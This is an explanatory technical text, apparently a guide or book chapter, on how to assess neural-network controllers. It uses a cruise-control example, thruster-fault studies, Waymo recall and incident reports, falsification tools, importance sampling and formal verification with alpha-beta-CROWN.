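The readings and the controller can both be correct while the machine no longer responds as it should. *Privileged Critic Training Enables Sensor-Free Thruster Fault Adaptation in End-to-End RL* (2026) describes such faults for a floating robot with eight thrusters:

applied thrust = s × command + δ

The same formula works for a car's acceleration. The last column gives the result for the written cruise control when the lead car holds a constant 30 m/s.

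| Fault | s | δ | Written cruise control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Degraded, such as a partly blocked thruster | Between 0 and 1 | 0 | Still settles at 52 m, but more slowly |
| Dead | 0 | 0 | Cannot correct its speed, so any difference keeps changing the gap |
| Stuck on, such as a jammed valve | 1 | Above 0 | Settles at 49.5 m if δ is 0.5 m/s² |

The floating robot's controller receives its position relative to the goal, its orientation and its speeds, but nothing about the state of the thrusters, so it can respond to a fault only after the robot has started to move wrongly. The written cruise control also responds only after the fault has affected the motion, but an assessor can calculate its response from two gains, while researchers generally measure a network's response.

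*Sim-to-Real Transfer and Robustness Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning Control with Integrated Perception* (2026) reports open-water fault tests of an unmanned boat that collects floating waste. When a thruster lost 10% or 30% of its effect, the boat succeeded in every trial and its distance error stayed within 5 cm, but it used more energy. When the right thruster lost 50%, the success rate fell to 0.93. In the failed run, the boat missed the target on its first approach and had to make another. Noise in the perception system doubled the boat's angular error from 0.18 to 0.36 radians (10 to 21 degrees), and a strong combination of faults raised it to 0.63 radians.

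These are good results for a network trained in simulation. An assessor should still record more than whether each run succeeded, because energy use rose before any run failed. An operator who monitored energy use could have noticed the worn thruster earlier.

In the satellite study, the effect of a fault depended on which parts failed. The researchers disabled the turning force about two of the satellite's three axes. With one pair disabled, the controller could still turn the antenna towards the Earth from every starting position. With either of the other pairs disabled, the antenna usually pointed at the Earth only for short periods. Some of this difference may come from the satellite's physics rather than the controller. Either way, the successful test alone would not have predicted the other two results.

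A controller's success against one kind of fault is also weak evidence that it will handle another. *Cerebellar-Inspired Residual Control for Fault Recovery* (2026) introduced faults in the actuators, the plant and the surroundings after training, with 30 runs for each case. Several specialised methods worked well for one simulated robot or one kind of fault but not consistently for others. The study's own method, which adds a corrective controller when performance stays poor, improved on the unaided network in every case.

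Networks do not necessarily handle faults worse than written rules. *Reinforcement Learning for Spacecraft and Space-Mission Autonomy* (2026) cites hardware tests in which a learned controller and two conventional ones ranked differently under sensor noise than when the controlled system behaved in ways the designers hadn't modelled. An assessor therefore has to compare learned and conventional controllers separately for each type of fault.

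### Conditions that training left out

A distribution shift is a difference between training and operating conditions. A shift that develops gradually, for example because a plant changes its raw materials, is often called drift. A network still gives an output in the new conditions, by extending whatever linear rule it has there.

That rule may never have affected a training score. Suppose the three-neuron network has a fourth neuron, max(0, 30 − D), with an output weight of 0.5, and the training data contain no distance below 30 m. The neuron's output is zero for every training example, so it can't affect the error, and training leaves its weight at the arbitrary starting value. When another car cuts in 10 m ahead, the neuron outputs 20 and adds 10 m/s² to the command, so the car accelerates at 3 m/s² instead of braking at 7 m/s².

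An output of 3 doesn't show whether it came from untested weights. Some networks also output a confidence value, but that comes from the same kind of calculation and can be just as wrong. A written formula also produces outputs beyond its tested range, but an engineer can see that k₁(D − D_safe) produces harder braking as the distance shrinks, and can add a line that rejects readings outside the intended range.

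### Detecting unfamiliar input

Since the network gives no warning, developers can add a separate detector that compares each input with the training data. The simplest version checks whether each reading lies within the range seen in training, but it misses unusual combinations of readings. Suppose speed averaged 20 m/s in training and distance 40 m, with standard deviations (typical spreads) of 5 m/s and 10 m, and the two usually rose together, with a correlation of 0.9. A speed of 30 m/s would be ordinary in fast traffic with a distance of 60 m but unusual with a distance of 20 m, even though each reading is two standard deviations from its average in both cases.

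The Mahalanobis distance takes the correlation into account. If z₁ and z₂ are the two readings' distances from their averages in standard deviations, and ρ is the correlation, then

d² = (z₁² − 2ρz₁z₂ + z₂²) / (1 − ρ²)

The value of d is about 2.1 for the ordinary combination and 8.9 for the dangerous one, so a limit of 4 would separate them. Camera images have far too many pixels for this to work well directly, but developers can apply the same idea to the network's internal values. They can also train several networks and raise an alarm when the outputs disagree, although networks with similar training may all extrapolate in the same wrong way.

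All these detectors measure how unusual an input is, not how dangerous it is. A radar frozen at 52 m gives a familiar reading, so a detector that checks each moment separately will miss the fault. A harmless change, such as new paint on a factory floor, may set off an alarm every few seconds.

False alarms can far outnumber real ones even if the detector is fairly accurate. Suppose it checks once a minute, and one minute in 10,000 is unfamiliar. If it catches 90% of those minutes and gives a false alarm in 1% of the others, more than 99 out of 100 alarms will be false. A stricter limit might reduce false alarms to one in 10,000 minutes but catch only half of the unfamiliar ones. CISA and its partners advise operators to compare the number of false alarms with how often the real event occurs. A developer's accuracy figure alone is not enough to make that comparison.

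A controller can also detect a hazard and still respond inadequately. In April 2026, an empty Waymo car on a road with a 40 mph limit detected flood water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down and drove on. Waymo reported this to the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). As an interim remedy, the company restricted where and when its cars could operate, to make them less likely to encounter flooded high-speed roads.

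If a controller responds to unfamiliar conditions by asking a person for help, the assessor must check how many vehicles may ask at once. On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a surge in requests created a backlog, and some cars waited so long that they added to the congestion. Fortune (2025) reported that some stopped in the middle of intersections.

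Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) notes that the power cut also knocked out cellular networks, which cars need to reach remote staff. Stanford Law School's Center for Internet and Society points out that some robotaxis blocked others, a problem that may be hard to resolve if remote assistance treats each car separately. A test with one car and one dark signal would not have revealed either problem. When faults share a cause, an assessor has to test them together, because one power cut can knock out the signals and the phone network and use up the remote staff's spare capacity.

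### Robotaxis in closed freeway lanes

A series of incidents in 2026 shows how hard it can be to correct a reaction to unfamiliar conditions. Waymo describes the first in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | In six events in Phoenix, cars drive past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones |
| After 20 April | Waymo restricts freeway driving until it has improved how cars recognise and respond to closures |
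| 18 May | Seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drive between cones into lanes under construction |
| 19 May | Waymo restricts freeway driving again |
| 16 to 29 June | Waymo updates the software; freeway driving begins to resume on 25 June |
| 11 November | California bars the cars from its freeways |

The filing attributes the behaviour to giving too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards "and/or failing to recognize the construction zone". These faults need different fixes, because better perception would help only if the car had failed to recognise the zone. The June update addressed both possibilities and made cars slow down when they detect a possible construction zone. The filing does not show which parts of the system were learned, so it would be wrong to attribute the fault to a neural network alone.

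*California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles cited recurring entries into active construction zones despite the corrective actions. In one case, three cars entered a closure on Highway 101, although without collisions or injuries, according to Waymo. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the company recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles later that month over closed freeway lanes and police hand signals. Waymo was still developing a remedy for the closed-lane problem, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*.

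The cars entered some closures by driving past signs on a ramp and others by driving between cones from the next lane. A person would see both as a closed road, but handling one correctly gives an assessor little assurance that the cars will handle the other.

### Finding the cause afterwards

When a written controller acts strangely, an engineer can work back through its rules to the readings that could have produced the action. A network can produce the same command from a vast number of inputs, so the engineer needs a log of the actual inputs and outputs. With a complete log, the investigation can proceed in three steps:

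1. Run the logged inputs through a stored copy of the approved network. If the commands differ from those in the log, something changed the weights, the software or the values in memory.
2. If the commands match, compare the inputs with independent evidence, such as video from another vehicle. A disagreement suggests a faulty sensor or a forged reading.
3. If the inputs were correct, simulate the action that an engineer would have expected from the same starting point. The network's surprising choice may have been the better one.

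The second step often cannot distinguish an attack from a fault, since a dirty radar and a forged signal can leave the same number in the log. The third step depends on the simulator being accurate in the situation that caused the surprise. In *Can AI Be Trusted in Industrial Automation?*, Thermos (2026) lists stale data, abnormal plant conditions, manipulation and a change by a supplier as possible causes of the same unsafe recommendation. Thermos, who works for a security company, also notes that the effects may appear in product quality or equipment reliability without setting off a security alert.

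Until somebody finds the cause, the operator does not know whether to replace a sensor, disconnect a network or leave the controller alone. Meanwhile, the plant either stays shut or runs with a fault that may recur. CISA and its partners therefore list longer recovery times among the effects of hard-to-explain AI.

Logs of the controller alone may also miss the cause of a fault. Waymo updated its cars in November 2025 because some were driving past stopped school buses. On 12 January 2026, another one passed a school bus in Austin, Texas, while children were boarding, which looked like the same fault. But the US National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), says that the car stopped and sent a remote worker a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The worker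 answered "No", and the car drove on. An investigator with only the sensor readings and the driving commands could easily have blamed the network.

### Why evidence expires with each update

According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo's original school-bus problem began with an August 2025 update that changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. The cars already had features to avoid holding up priority vehicles, including school buses. After the update, cars that had stopped for a bus sometimes calculated that they were in its way and moved off to clear the road. The first known case occurred on 22 September, and Waymo installed a correction between 5 and 17 November. The company linked 12 traffic citations to the fault but no collisions.

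Any earlier tests of those features with school buses could have been sound without showing how the new release would behave, because the changed predictions altered what the features did.

Retraining a network can cause similar trouble within a single component. Suppose an engineer wants the three-neuron network to brake less sharply at 49 m, and retrains it only on distances between 48 and 50 m. Training changes the weight on h₂ from −1.5 to −0.3.

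| Distance | Before retraining (m/s²) | After retraining (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|
| 55 m | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 49 m | −1.6 | −0.4 |
| 40 m | −4 | **+8** |

The network now passes the test at 49 m but accelerates hard at 40 m. Below 48 m, the weight of +1.5 on h₃ used to cancel most of the effect of h₂. Since h₃ was off for all the new examples, training left that weight unchanged. Developers can reduce this risk by mixing old examples with the new ones, but this protects only the situations that the examples cover.

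After retraining, the assessor can at least run every recorded input through the old and new versions of the network and examine where their outputs differ most. Evidence about unchanged parts, such as a mechanical brake, remains useful. But driving records from earlier versions are weaker evidence about the new one, and a total such as Waymo's 200 million miles combines miles driven by many releases.

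Even a targeted correction must be checked against new evidence from operation. In November 2026, the regulator opened an inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles because most of the reported school-bus violations had happened after the company said the fix was complete (Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*, 2026). The inquiry has not yet determined what caused the violations, and the January case shows that they may not all have the same cause. Waymo says it has received no school-bus citations since March 2026 (St-Pierre, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*, 2026).

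The evidence from an assessment eventually goes out of date even if the controller never changes, because the plant and its surroundings do. CISA and its partners recommend regular updates with new operating data, partly to counter this drift. An operator who follows that advice has to budget for a new assessment after each update, and needs a contract that requires the supplier to announce every change to the model.

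## Scenario testing and the search for failures

Assessors run scenarios to estimate how often the closed loop will fail and to search for combinations of conditions that would break it. Predicting the effect of one false reading or one worn part is not enough for either purpose. Each scenario fully describes one situation: the starting state, what happens around the machine and any interference with it. Engineers test rule-based controllers this way too, but they can read the thresholds where behaviour changes directly from the rules and place a test on either side of each. They usually have to run a trained network to find where its behaviour changes.

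### Turning a requirement into a number

The assessor starts by deciding what may vary. The cruise-control benchmark varies only the starting speeds and positions of the two cars. A more useful scenario space would add the lead car's acceleration in each of the five seconds and the error an attacker adds to the radar distance in each second. With the starting distance, the controlled car's speed and the relative speed, that makes 13 numbers. Trying ten values of each would take 10¹³ simulations, or about 317 years at a thousand per second, so any test covers only a tiny sample of the possible scenarios.

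The specification also has to become a number, so that software can tell a narrow pass from a comfortable one. For the cruise control it is

robustness = smallest value of (distance − safe distance) during the run

A negative robustness value means failure. In the benchmark, a car that holds 30.2 m/s from the least favourable starting gap scores about +15 m, and one that accelerates at 2 m/s² scores about −18 m. The formula must use the true distance from the simulator. When an attacker adds 10 m to every radar reading, the written cruise control settles 10 m too close, but the robustness calculated from the radar readings is zero instead of −10 m.

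Engineers write such requirements in signal temporal logic (STL), a notation for statements about measurements over time. The cruise-control requirement is G[0,5](distance − safe distance ≥ 0), which means that the distance must be at least the safe distance at every moment from 0 to 5 seconds. The G stands for "globally". *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak, 2026) gives the calculation that matches each logical term.

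| Requirement | Robustness |
|---|---|
| A holds at every moment | Smallest margin of A over the period |
| A holds at some moment | Largest margin of A over the period |
| A and B both hold | The smaller of the two margins |
| A does not hold | The margin of A with its sign reversed |

### From the simulator to the plant

CISA and its partner agencies recommend starting on equipment reserved for testing, where crude simulations can be repeated quickly many times, and moving to more realistic equipment as the system matures. A later stage is hardware-in-the-loop testing, in which the real control computer controls a simulated plant. This can expose faults that a pure simulation misses. For example, if the network takes 150 milliseconds to make a decision that is due every 100, the delay won't show up in a simulator that waits for each answer.

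The controller should move to the real plant only after enough of this testing, and testing should continue there. At first, the operator can limit the speed, weather conditions or range of commands under which it runs, or have people approve each action, as the plant in Yokkaichi did for six months. Each stage costs more per run than the one before, so the assessor can't repeat every scenario at every stage. A sensible selection includes the worst scenarios from the simulator and some random ones, because the random ones give a less biased estimate of how often the simulator was wrong.

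### What 3,000 clean runs establish

The simplest way to choose scenarios is at random. If the true failure rate is p, the chance that n independent runs all pass is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If a controller fails in 0.1% of runs, the chance of seeing no failures in 3,000 runs is about 5%. An assessor who sees none in 3,000 runs can therefore say, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below about 0.1%. For any large number n of runs without a failure, the limit is roughly 3/n. This holds only if the assessor draws the scenarios independently and about as often as they will occur in operation. Moments from one long drive can't be counted as separate runs because they aren't independent.

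If the network has a weakness that fills one millionth of the scenario space, the 3,000 runs will miss it about 99.7% of the time. Random conditions will trigger it once in a million runs on average, but an attacker who knows the weakness and can set up the conditions for it can cause the failure every time.

Reliability depends on how much of the scenario space fails and how often those parts occur, while security depends on whether an attacker can reach any failing part. Adding random runs is a very slow way to find such parts, since it takes about three million to have a 95% chance of hitting this weakness at least once.

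### Searching for a failure

Falsification replaces random sampling with a directed search for a scenario that breaks the specification:

1. Describe the scenario as a list of numbers and choose a first set of values.
2. Simulate it and calculate the robustness.
3. Let an optimiser, a program that looks for lower values, choose the next set from the results so far.
4. Repeat until the robustness is negative or the budget runs out.
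5. Run any failing scenario again, preferably with a different simulator.

Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues use a simulated car with an automatic gearbox, which must not exceed a speed of 120 in the first 20 seconds. Seven numbers set the throttle at successive points in time, and three set the brake. With full throttle at the first three points and none afterwards, the speed in that period peaks at 119.6. This gives a robustness, the margin below the limit, of about 0.4. Full throttle throughout raises the peak to 120.2 and lowers the robustness to −0.2, which violates the requirement. Random testing never found a violation in ten attempts of up to 1,500 simulations each. A violation requires nearly full throttle and hardly any braking at several points in the same run, a combination that independent random numbers seldom produce.

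These attempts come from the falsification category of the ARCH competition, which also supplies the cruise-control benchmark. Two of the competition's systems have neural-network controllers. One controller holds a magnet in mid-air and has to return it to within a certain distance of its target after a disturbance. The other has to keep the pressure in a steam condenser between 87 and 87.5 from second 30 to second 35. The table gives the number of successful attempts out of ten, with the average number of simulations in brackets.

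| Requirement | Random testing | FReaK | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magnet, narrow tolerance | 10 (38.6) | 10 (2.0) | 1 (97) |
| Magnet, wider tolerance | 0 | 10 (30.9) | 0 |
| Steam condenser | 0 | 10 (45.1) | 0 |

FReaK fits a simple linear model to the simulations so far, calculates which input brings that model closest to failure, and tries that input in the full simulation. The two magnet requirements differ only slightly, with permitted errors of 0.065 and 0.085 for a target position of 2. Yet random testing always found a failure of the stricter requirement and never found the failure of the looser one.

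For the condenser, random testing produced 15,000 runs without a failure, which by the formula above put the failure rate below about 0.02%. FReaK needed 45 simulations on average to find a failure. Competitors could choose how to describe the input signals, so the two methods may not have searched the same inputs. Even so, an assessor with only the random results would have seen a very low failure rate for a controller that someone could make fail within an afternoon.

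A failed search, like a failed attack, is weak evidence of safety. In 2026, when FReaK did not enter, no competing tool found an input that broke the condenser requirement (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026, *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report*). One tool, Part-X, also estimates what share of the input space fails. Its upper limit for the condenser, at 95% confidence, was zero in the version where competitors could choose the form of the input. In a benchmark about five cars following one another, Part-X found failures in nine of ten attempts and still gave an upper limit of zero. An estimate of this share can miss a very small failing region.

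### What helps a search and what misleads it

The language model in the table was gpt-5-mini, a small OpenAI model. It read the requirement, the signal names and the results so far before proposing each new input. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues tested it on 21 requirements. It matched or beat the best competition tool on 14, and on six it found a failure with its first simulation in every attempt. Each attempt was limited to 100 simulations, so a higher limit might have improved the results for the magnet and condenser.

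Much of its advantage came from descriptive input names. On the speed requirement, an even smaller model needed 25.2 simulations on average when the inputs had only index numbers, and failed in one of ten attempts. With names such as "throttle" and "speed", it needed 1.4 on average and always succeeded. Names are useful when a failure has a physical explanation that a driver could guess. They help much less when a network fails at a reading with no such explanation, as can happen with the sudden braking at 48 m in the four-neuron example.

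Robustness values don't always indicate whether the optimiser is getting closer to a failure. Gears are whole numbers, so for requirements about gear changes, the robustness often stays at the same value, such as 0.5, even when the inputs change.

The search can also be less effective when a requirement combines signals measured in different units. Suppose a requirement is met if a car's speed is below 100 mph or its engine speed is below 4,300 rpm. At 105 mph and 4,250 rpm, the margins are −5 and 50, and the robustness is the larger one, 50. Reducing the car's speed to 101 mph leaves the robustness at 50, so the optimiser gets no information about that speed. Rescaling the signals helps, and one competition tool, ForeSee, avoids comparing them by searching different parts of the requirement separately. An assessor who receives a report of a failed search should ask how the robustness changed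 during it, because a search in which it stayed flat for 1,500 simulations was little better than random testing.

### RampoNN and the advantage of readable code

A falsifier can do much better if it can read the controller. *RampoNN* (Tsujio, Al Faruque and Shoukry, 2025) tested this on two hand-written control programs. One operates the valves of a water tank whose level must not exceed 8 for 30 seconds. The other sets the throttle of a car engine under the requirement about 100 mph and 4,300 rpm. The neural networks are part of the testing tool: one predicts how the plant will respond, and another calculates the robustness.

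Each program has four branches, and the controller follows one of them at each step, so ten steps give 4¹⁰, or about a million, possible sequences. RampoNN calculates the lowest and highest command each branch can produce, then bounds the robustness of whole groups of sequences at once. If a group's lower bound is above zero, none of its sequences can fail, and the tool discards the group. An ordinary falsifier, S-TaLiRo, searches the rest. It varies the starting state and the signals added to the sensor readings, so it can find failures that an attacker could cause with false data.

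| Method | Result with a three-hour limit |
|---|---|
| S-TaLiRo alone | Ran out of time without finding the failures that need many steps |
| Rampo, an earlier tool, with S-TaLiRo | Searched the whole tree but found fewer failures |
| RampoNN with ordinary ReLU networks | Discarded almost nothing, ran out of time and found no failures |
| RampoNN | Found the most, including engine failures over ten steps that no other method found |

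RampoNN reduced the time needed by up to 98.27%. The version with ReLU networks did badly because its bounds were too loose. RampoNN's own networks use polynomials instead, which allows much tighter bounds.

Tsujio and colleagues also used RampoNN to repair an engine controller. The first version had a single formula, and RampoNN took 40 seconds to find a way to make the car exceed the speed limit. The developer added a second formula for speeds above 80 mph. This removed the first failure but created another, in which the car spent five steps under the old formula and then five under the new one. RampoNN found this failure in about a minute. It searched a third version, with four branches, for 17 minutes and found no failures. This does not prove that the sequences it could not discard are safe, and the discarded ones are safe only if the real engine stays within the plant model's assumed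 error.

An assessor of a learned controller lacks most of this advantage. The engine program has four branches with known conditions, while the cruise-control network has up to 10³⁰ combinations of active neurons at every step. Software can still calculate bounds for a network, but it can't list a few branches and work through their sequences.

### Likely failures and rare ones

A falsifier may report a failure that requires an absurd series of coincidences. Adaptive stress testing looks for the most likely failure instead. Researchers developed it for aircraft collision-avoidance systems. A reinforcement-learning agent chooses the disturbances at each step, such as sensor errors or movements of other vehicles, and training maximises

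total = sum of log p(disturbance) − penalty

Here p is the probability of each disturbance in normal operation. The penalty is zero if the system fails; otherwise it is large and grows with the remaining robustness. The agent therefore learns to cause a failure with the most likely disturbances it can find.

Suppose sensor errors follow a normal distribution, and two sequences of errors make the cruise control fail. One has ten errors of two standard deviations each, and the other has a single error of six. Each error lowers the log probability by half the square of its size in standard deviations, so the ten small errors lower it by 20 and the single large one by 18. The single error is about seven times as likely, even though it looks more extreme.

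This weighting is misleading for a security assessment because an attacker can produce ten coordinated errors as easily as one. The assessor can keep the agent but drop the probabilities, so that the agent can choose anything within the limits set for the attacker. CRLFal, a new tool in the 2026 competition, also trains an agent to choose inputs step by step and does not reward likely ones. It found a violation of the speed requirement in all ten attempts, after about 31 simulations on average.

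Neither method estimates how often failures occur. Rare-event sampling does. The most common version, importance sampling, makes dangerous situations more frequent in the test and then corrects for that:

estimated failure rate = (1/n) × sum over the failed runs of p(x)/q(x)

In this formula, p(x) is the probability of scenario x in real operation and q(x) is its probability in the test. Suppose another car cuts in dangerously on one trip in 10,000, and the controller crashes in a tenth of these cases. Ordinary testing would produce one crash per 100,000 trips on average. If the test makes the cut-in happen on half of the trips, 1,000 trips produce about 50 crashes. Each crash is weighted by 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002, so the estimate is 50 × 0.0002/1,000, or one crash in 100,000 trips, which is the correct rate.

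The correction is accurate only if p(x) is. If dangerous cut-ins are really ten times as common as p(x) implies, so are the crashes. If an attacker is causing the cut-ins, historical frequencies don't apply. A security assessor can still replay the 50 crashes as examples of what a hostile driver could do.

### A thousand times the human crash rate

The largest recent application is *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, University of Michigan, 2026), which proposes two tests that an outside assessor can run without any knowledge of a car's software. The first resembles a driving test, with a fixed list of skills. The second puts the car in simulated traffic and uses importance sampling to estimate its crash rate. Importance sampling is needed because crashes are rare. Human drivers in Michigan have about three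 crashes per million miles, so showing with 95% confidence that a car does no worse would otherwise take about a million miles without a crash.

In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026), Liu, Wang and colleagues applied both tests to Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system. They built the skill tests from recordings of real traffic. For a car cutting in, they described each of 11,701 examples by its relative speed and distance. They calculated how hard the automated car would have to brake, left out the trivial and impossible cases, and tested the difficult ones most densely. They ran each case three times and counted it as failed if the car collided even once.

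Autoware passed 6 of the 14 skills. It handled the cut-ins without a collision, but collided in 79% of runs where a pedestrian crossed the road away from a crossing and in 71% where an oncoming vehicle strayed into its lane. Failures were much harder to find on unprotected left turns, where oncoming traffic also has a green light, because Autoware collided in only 2.6% of runs. A tester who tried 20 such runs at random would have had about a 60% chance of seeing no collision.

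In the second test, Autoware attempted about 3,500 laps of a simulated town, with each attempt ending early if it crashed. The estimated rate was 3.01 crashes per thousand miles, about 1,000 times the human rate. *TeraSim* (2025), an earlier report on the same simulator, gave 4.16 crashes per thousand miles and a ratio of about 2,000. More than half of the difference between the two ratios comes from the human figure, which was 1.86 crashes per million miles in the earlier report and 3.00 in the later one. Anyone who quotes such a ratio should say which human drivers it refers to.

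The laps also revealed faults that were not on the list. In a small roundabout, Autoware sometimes replanned its path around an entering car and then stopped permanently. This happened only when the two cars were in a particular relative position. The developers fixed the fault after Liu and colleagues reported it. Until then, another driver who knew the position could have blocked the roundabout without tampering with Autoware's software.

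Liu and colleagues bypassed Autoware's cameras and other sensors and gave it the exact positions of all other road users. The results therefore apply mainly to its planning software, which is largely conventional code. They give no evidence about errors in a vision network or attacks that falsify sensor readings, and the crash rate with real sensors could be higher. The method needs no access to the code, so it would work equally well on a neural network.

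### When the simulator is wrong

A simulator can hide a failure if the simulated car performs slightly better than the real one. Suppose the simulated brakes respond at once but the real ones take an extra 0.3 seconds. If the car is approaching the one ahead at 10 m/s, it loses 3 m before braking starts, so a simulated robustness of +2 m becomes about −1 m on the road. An assessor can look for such errors by replaying the real car's recorded commands in the simulator and comparing the simulated distances with the recorded ones. If they differ by up to 3 m, a simulated robustness of +2 m does not count as a pass. This comparison can still miss large errors, because most recordings come from gentle driving, while a falsifier tends to produce violent manoeuvres, for which the simulator may be much less accurate.

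The opposite error, reporting a failure that could never happen, is also common. An optimiser will use any flaw in the simulator that lowers the robustness, and the failure it finds may depend on that flaw. In the competition, Khandait and colleagues rerun the inputs that each team submits. They couldn't confirm some of the failures found by FalCAuN, a tool that checks the signals only at certain moments. Rerunning an input takes little work compared with redesigning a controller to prevent an impossible failure.

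In driving simulations, the other road users are part of the plant model. Liu and colleagues' simulated drivers crash 2.93 times per million miles, close to the real figure of 3.00, and the mix of crash types is also similar. The researchers had no real data to compare with the simulated traffic density, speeds and waiting times. Human drivers may also treat a hesitant automated car differently from how they treat each other, and the historical crash rate contains little information about that.

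Liu and colleagues reduced part of the gap by driving a real car with Autoware round an empty test track while a computer added virtual traffic. The tyres, brakes and steering were real, and a collision with a virtual car did no damage. In one run, a virtual car ran a red light, and Autoware braked but still hit it. They also tested a Tesla with an older version of its driving software, using a dummy car and a dummy child on low robotic platforms. The Tesla passed all ten cases. Even if these had been random draws from everyday traffic, ten passes would only show that the failure rate was below about 26%.

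### Scenarios that nobody wrote down

A list of scenarios contains the situations its writers thought of, often accidents that people have already had. The 14 skills correspond to crash types that make up 63.3% of reported crashes in the surrounding county. Those crashes were between human drivers, and an automated car may fail in situations that people find easy. Liu and colleagues cite research in which more than 90% of automated-vehicle crashes involved no unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand. A tester who concentrates on dramatic events could miss most of these crashes. The list is too narrow if incident reports or randomly generated traffic keep revealing failures unlike anything on it.

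Coverage measures are meant to find the gaps automatically. Some count how many cells of a grid over the scenario space contain a test, and others count how many of the network's neurons have been active. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025) describes *FalsifAI* as the first coverage-guided falsifier for systems with neural-network controllers. *FalsifAI* combines a coverage measure with robustness. It keeps inputs that increase coverage, because they lead to new behaviour, and searches near promising ones for inputs that give lower robustness.

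High coverage is not evidence of safety. The four-neuron cruise control has thresholds at 60, 50, 48 and 46 m. Every neuron is off in a test at 70 m and on in a test at 40 m, so these two tests give complete neuron coverage but miss the hard braking at 48 m. A stricter measure could require every combination of active neurons that can occur, which takes five tests here but an impossible number for the benchmark network. Low coverage is more useful because it identifies untested behaviour. An assessor can check whether a coverage measure tracks risk by taking known failures and seeing whether test sets with higher coverage find more of them.

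### Passing the test by practising it

Developers use failed tests to improve a controller. If they retrain the network on the scenarios it failed and it then passes the same tests, this mostly shows that it has learned those scenarios. For example, extra training on a known attack protected KataGo against the original attacker but not against a retrained one.

Choosing among versions can have the same effect, even if no one trains on the test. A network with a true failure rate of 0.1% has about a 5% chance of passing 3,000 random runs. If a developer trains 20 such networks from different random seeds and tests each one, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. A network selected this way has the same clean record as one that passed on the first attempt, so the assessor needs to know how many versions the developer tried.

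The usual sign of this problem is a higher failure rate on new scenarios than on familiar ones. Liu and colleagues make their test harder to prepare for by changing the starting positions and behaviour of the other vehicles on every lap. An assessor can also keep some scenarios secret, but once the developers have seen which of them the controller failed, the assessor needs new ones to test the next version.

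## Proving limits on the network's output

Formal verification mathematically proves a property for every input in a stated set, including inputs that tests and attack searches never tried. For the cruise-control car, it could prove that the network never commands acceleration when the radar reading is below 50 m. Such a proof covers a single decision, not the car's behaviour over time.

### What a verification query asks

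A verification query consists of a network, a set of inputs and a limit on the output. It asks whether the limit holds for every input in the set. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, write it as

F(x) > 0 for all x in B

B is a box, meaning a lowest and a highest value for each input. F is any quantity that should stay positive. For example, if the acceleration must stay below 2 m/s², F(x) is 2 minus the network's output.

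A verifier is a program that tries to answer such queries. It can prove the limit, produce a counterexample or run out of time. Suppose the query is whether the three-neuron cruise control ever accelerates at or below the safe distance of 52 m. At 51 m it commands +0.1 m/s², so 51 m is a counterexample. If the set of inputs only goes up to 50 m, the limit holds and a verifier can prove it.

Queries of this kind can also cover observation attacks. The assessor fixes the true readings and makes the box contain every false reading within the attacker's limit. A proof then shows that none of those false readings can cause the unwanted output for that one decision.

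### Bounding the output of two neurons

A network with only two neurons is enough to show how verifiers calculate their bounds:

y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), for x from −1 to 1

One neuron passes on positive values of x, and the other passes on negative values with the sign reversed. The output y is therefore the absolute value of x, which lies between 0 and 1. Suppose the query is whether y always stays below 1.5.

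The simplest method, interval arithmetic, carries the lowest and highest possible values forward through the network. Each neuron's output lies between 0 and 1, so the sum lies between 0 and 2. This bound is correct but too loose to answer the query, because the method treats the two neurons as independent when they can't both output 1 for the same x.

Splitting the inputs at x = 0 solves the problem. For x from 0 to 1, the second neuron is off and y = x. For x from −1 to 0, the first neuron is off and y = −x. Both halves give the true output range, 0 to 1.

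Another method gets the same upper limit without splitting. It encloses each ReLU between two straight lines. If a neuron's weighted sum z can range from a negative value l to a positive value u, then

αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

for any slope α between 0 and 1. In the example, l is −1 and u is 1, so ReLU(x) is at most (x + 1)/2 and ReLU(−x) is at most (1 − x)/2. When we add these two bounds, x cancels and leaves y ≤ 1.

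The lower bound depends on the slopes. With slopes of 1 and 0 for the two neurons, the bound is y ≥ x, which only shows that y is at least −1. With equal slopes, x cancels again and the bound is 0, the true minimum. Alpha-beta-CROWN adjusts the slopes to get the tightest bound it can, which is where the "alpha" in its name comes from.

In a larger network, the verifier starts from the output and works backwards. It replaces each neuron with one of its two lines, layer by layer, until the formula contains only the network's inputs. Researchers call this bound propagation. The verifier can then easily find the formula's extreme values, because a linear formula always reaches them at corners of the box of allowed inputs. Li and colleagues note that the backward pass takes about as long as one gradient calculation in training.

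### Splitting until the bounds are tight enough

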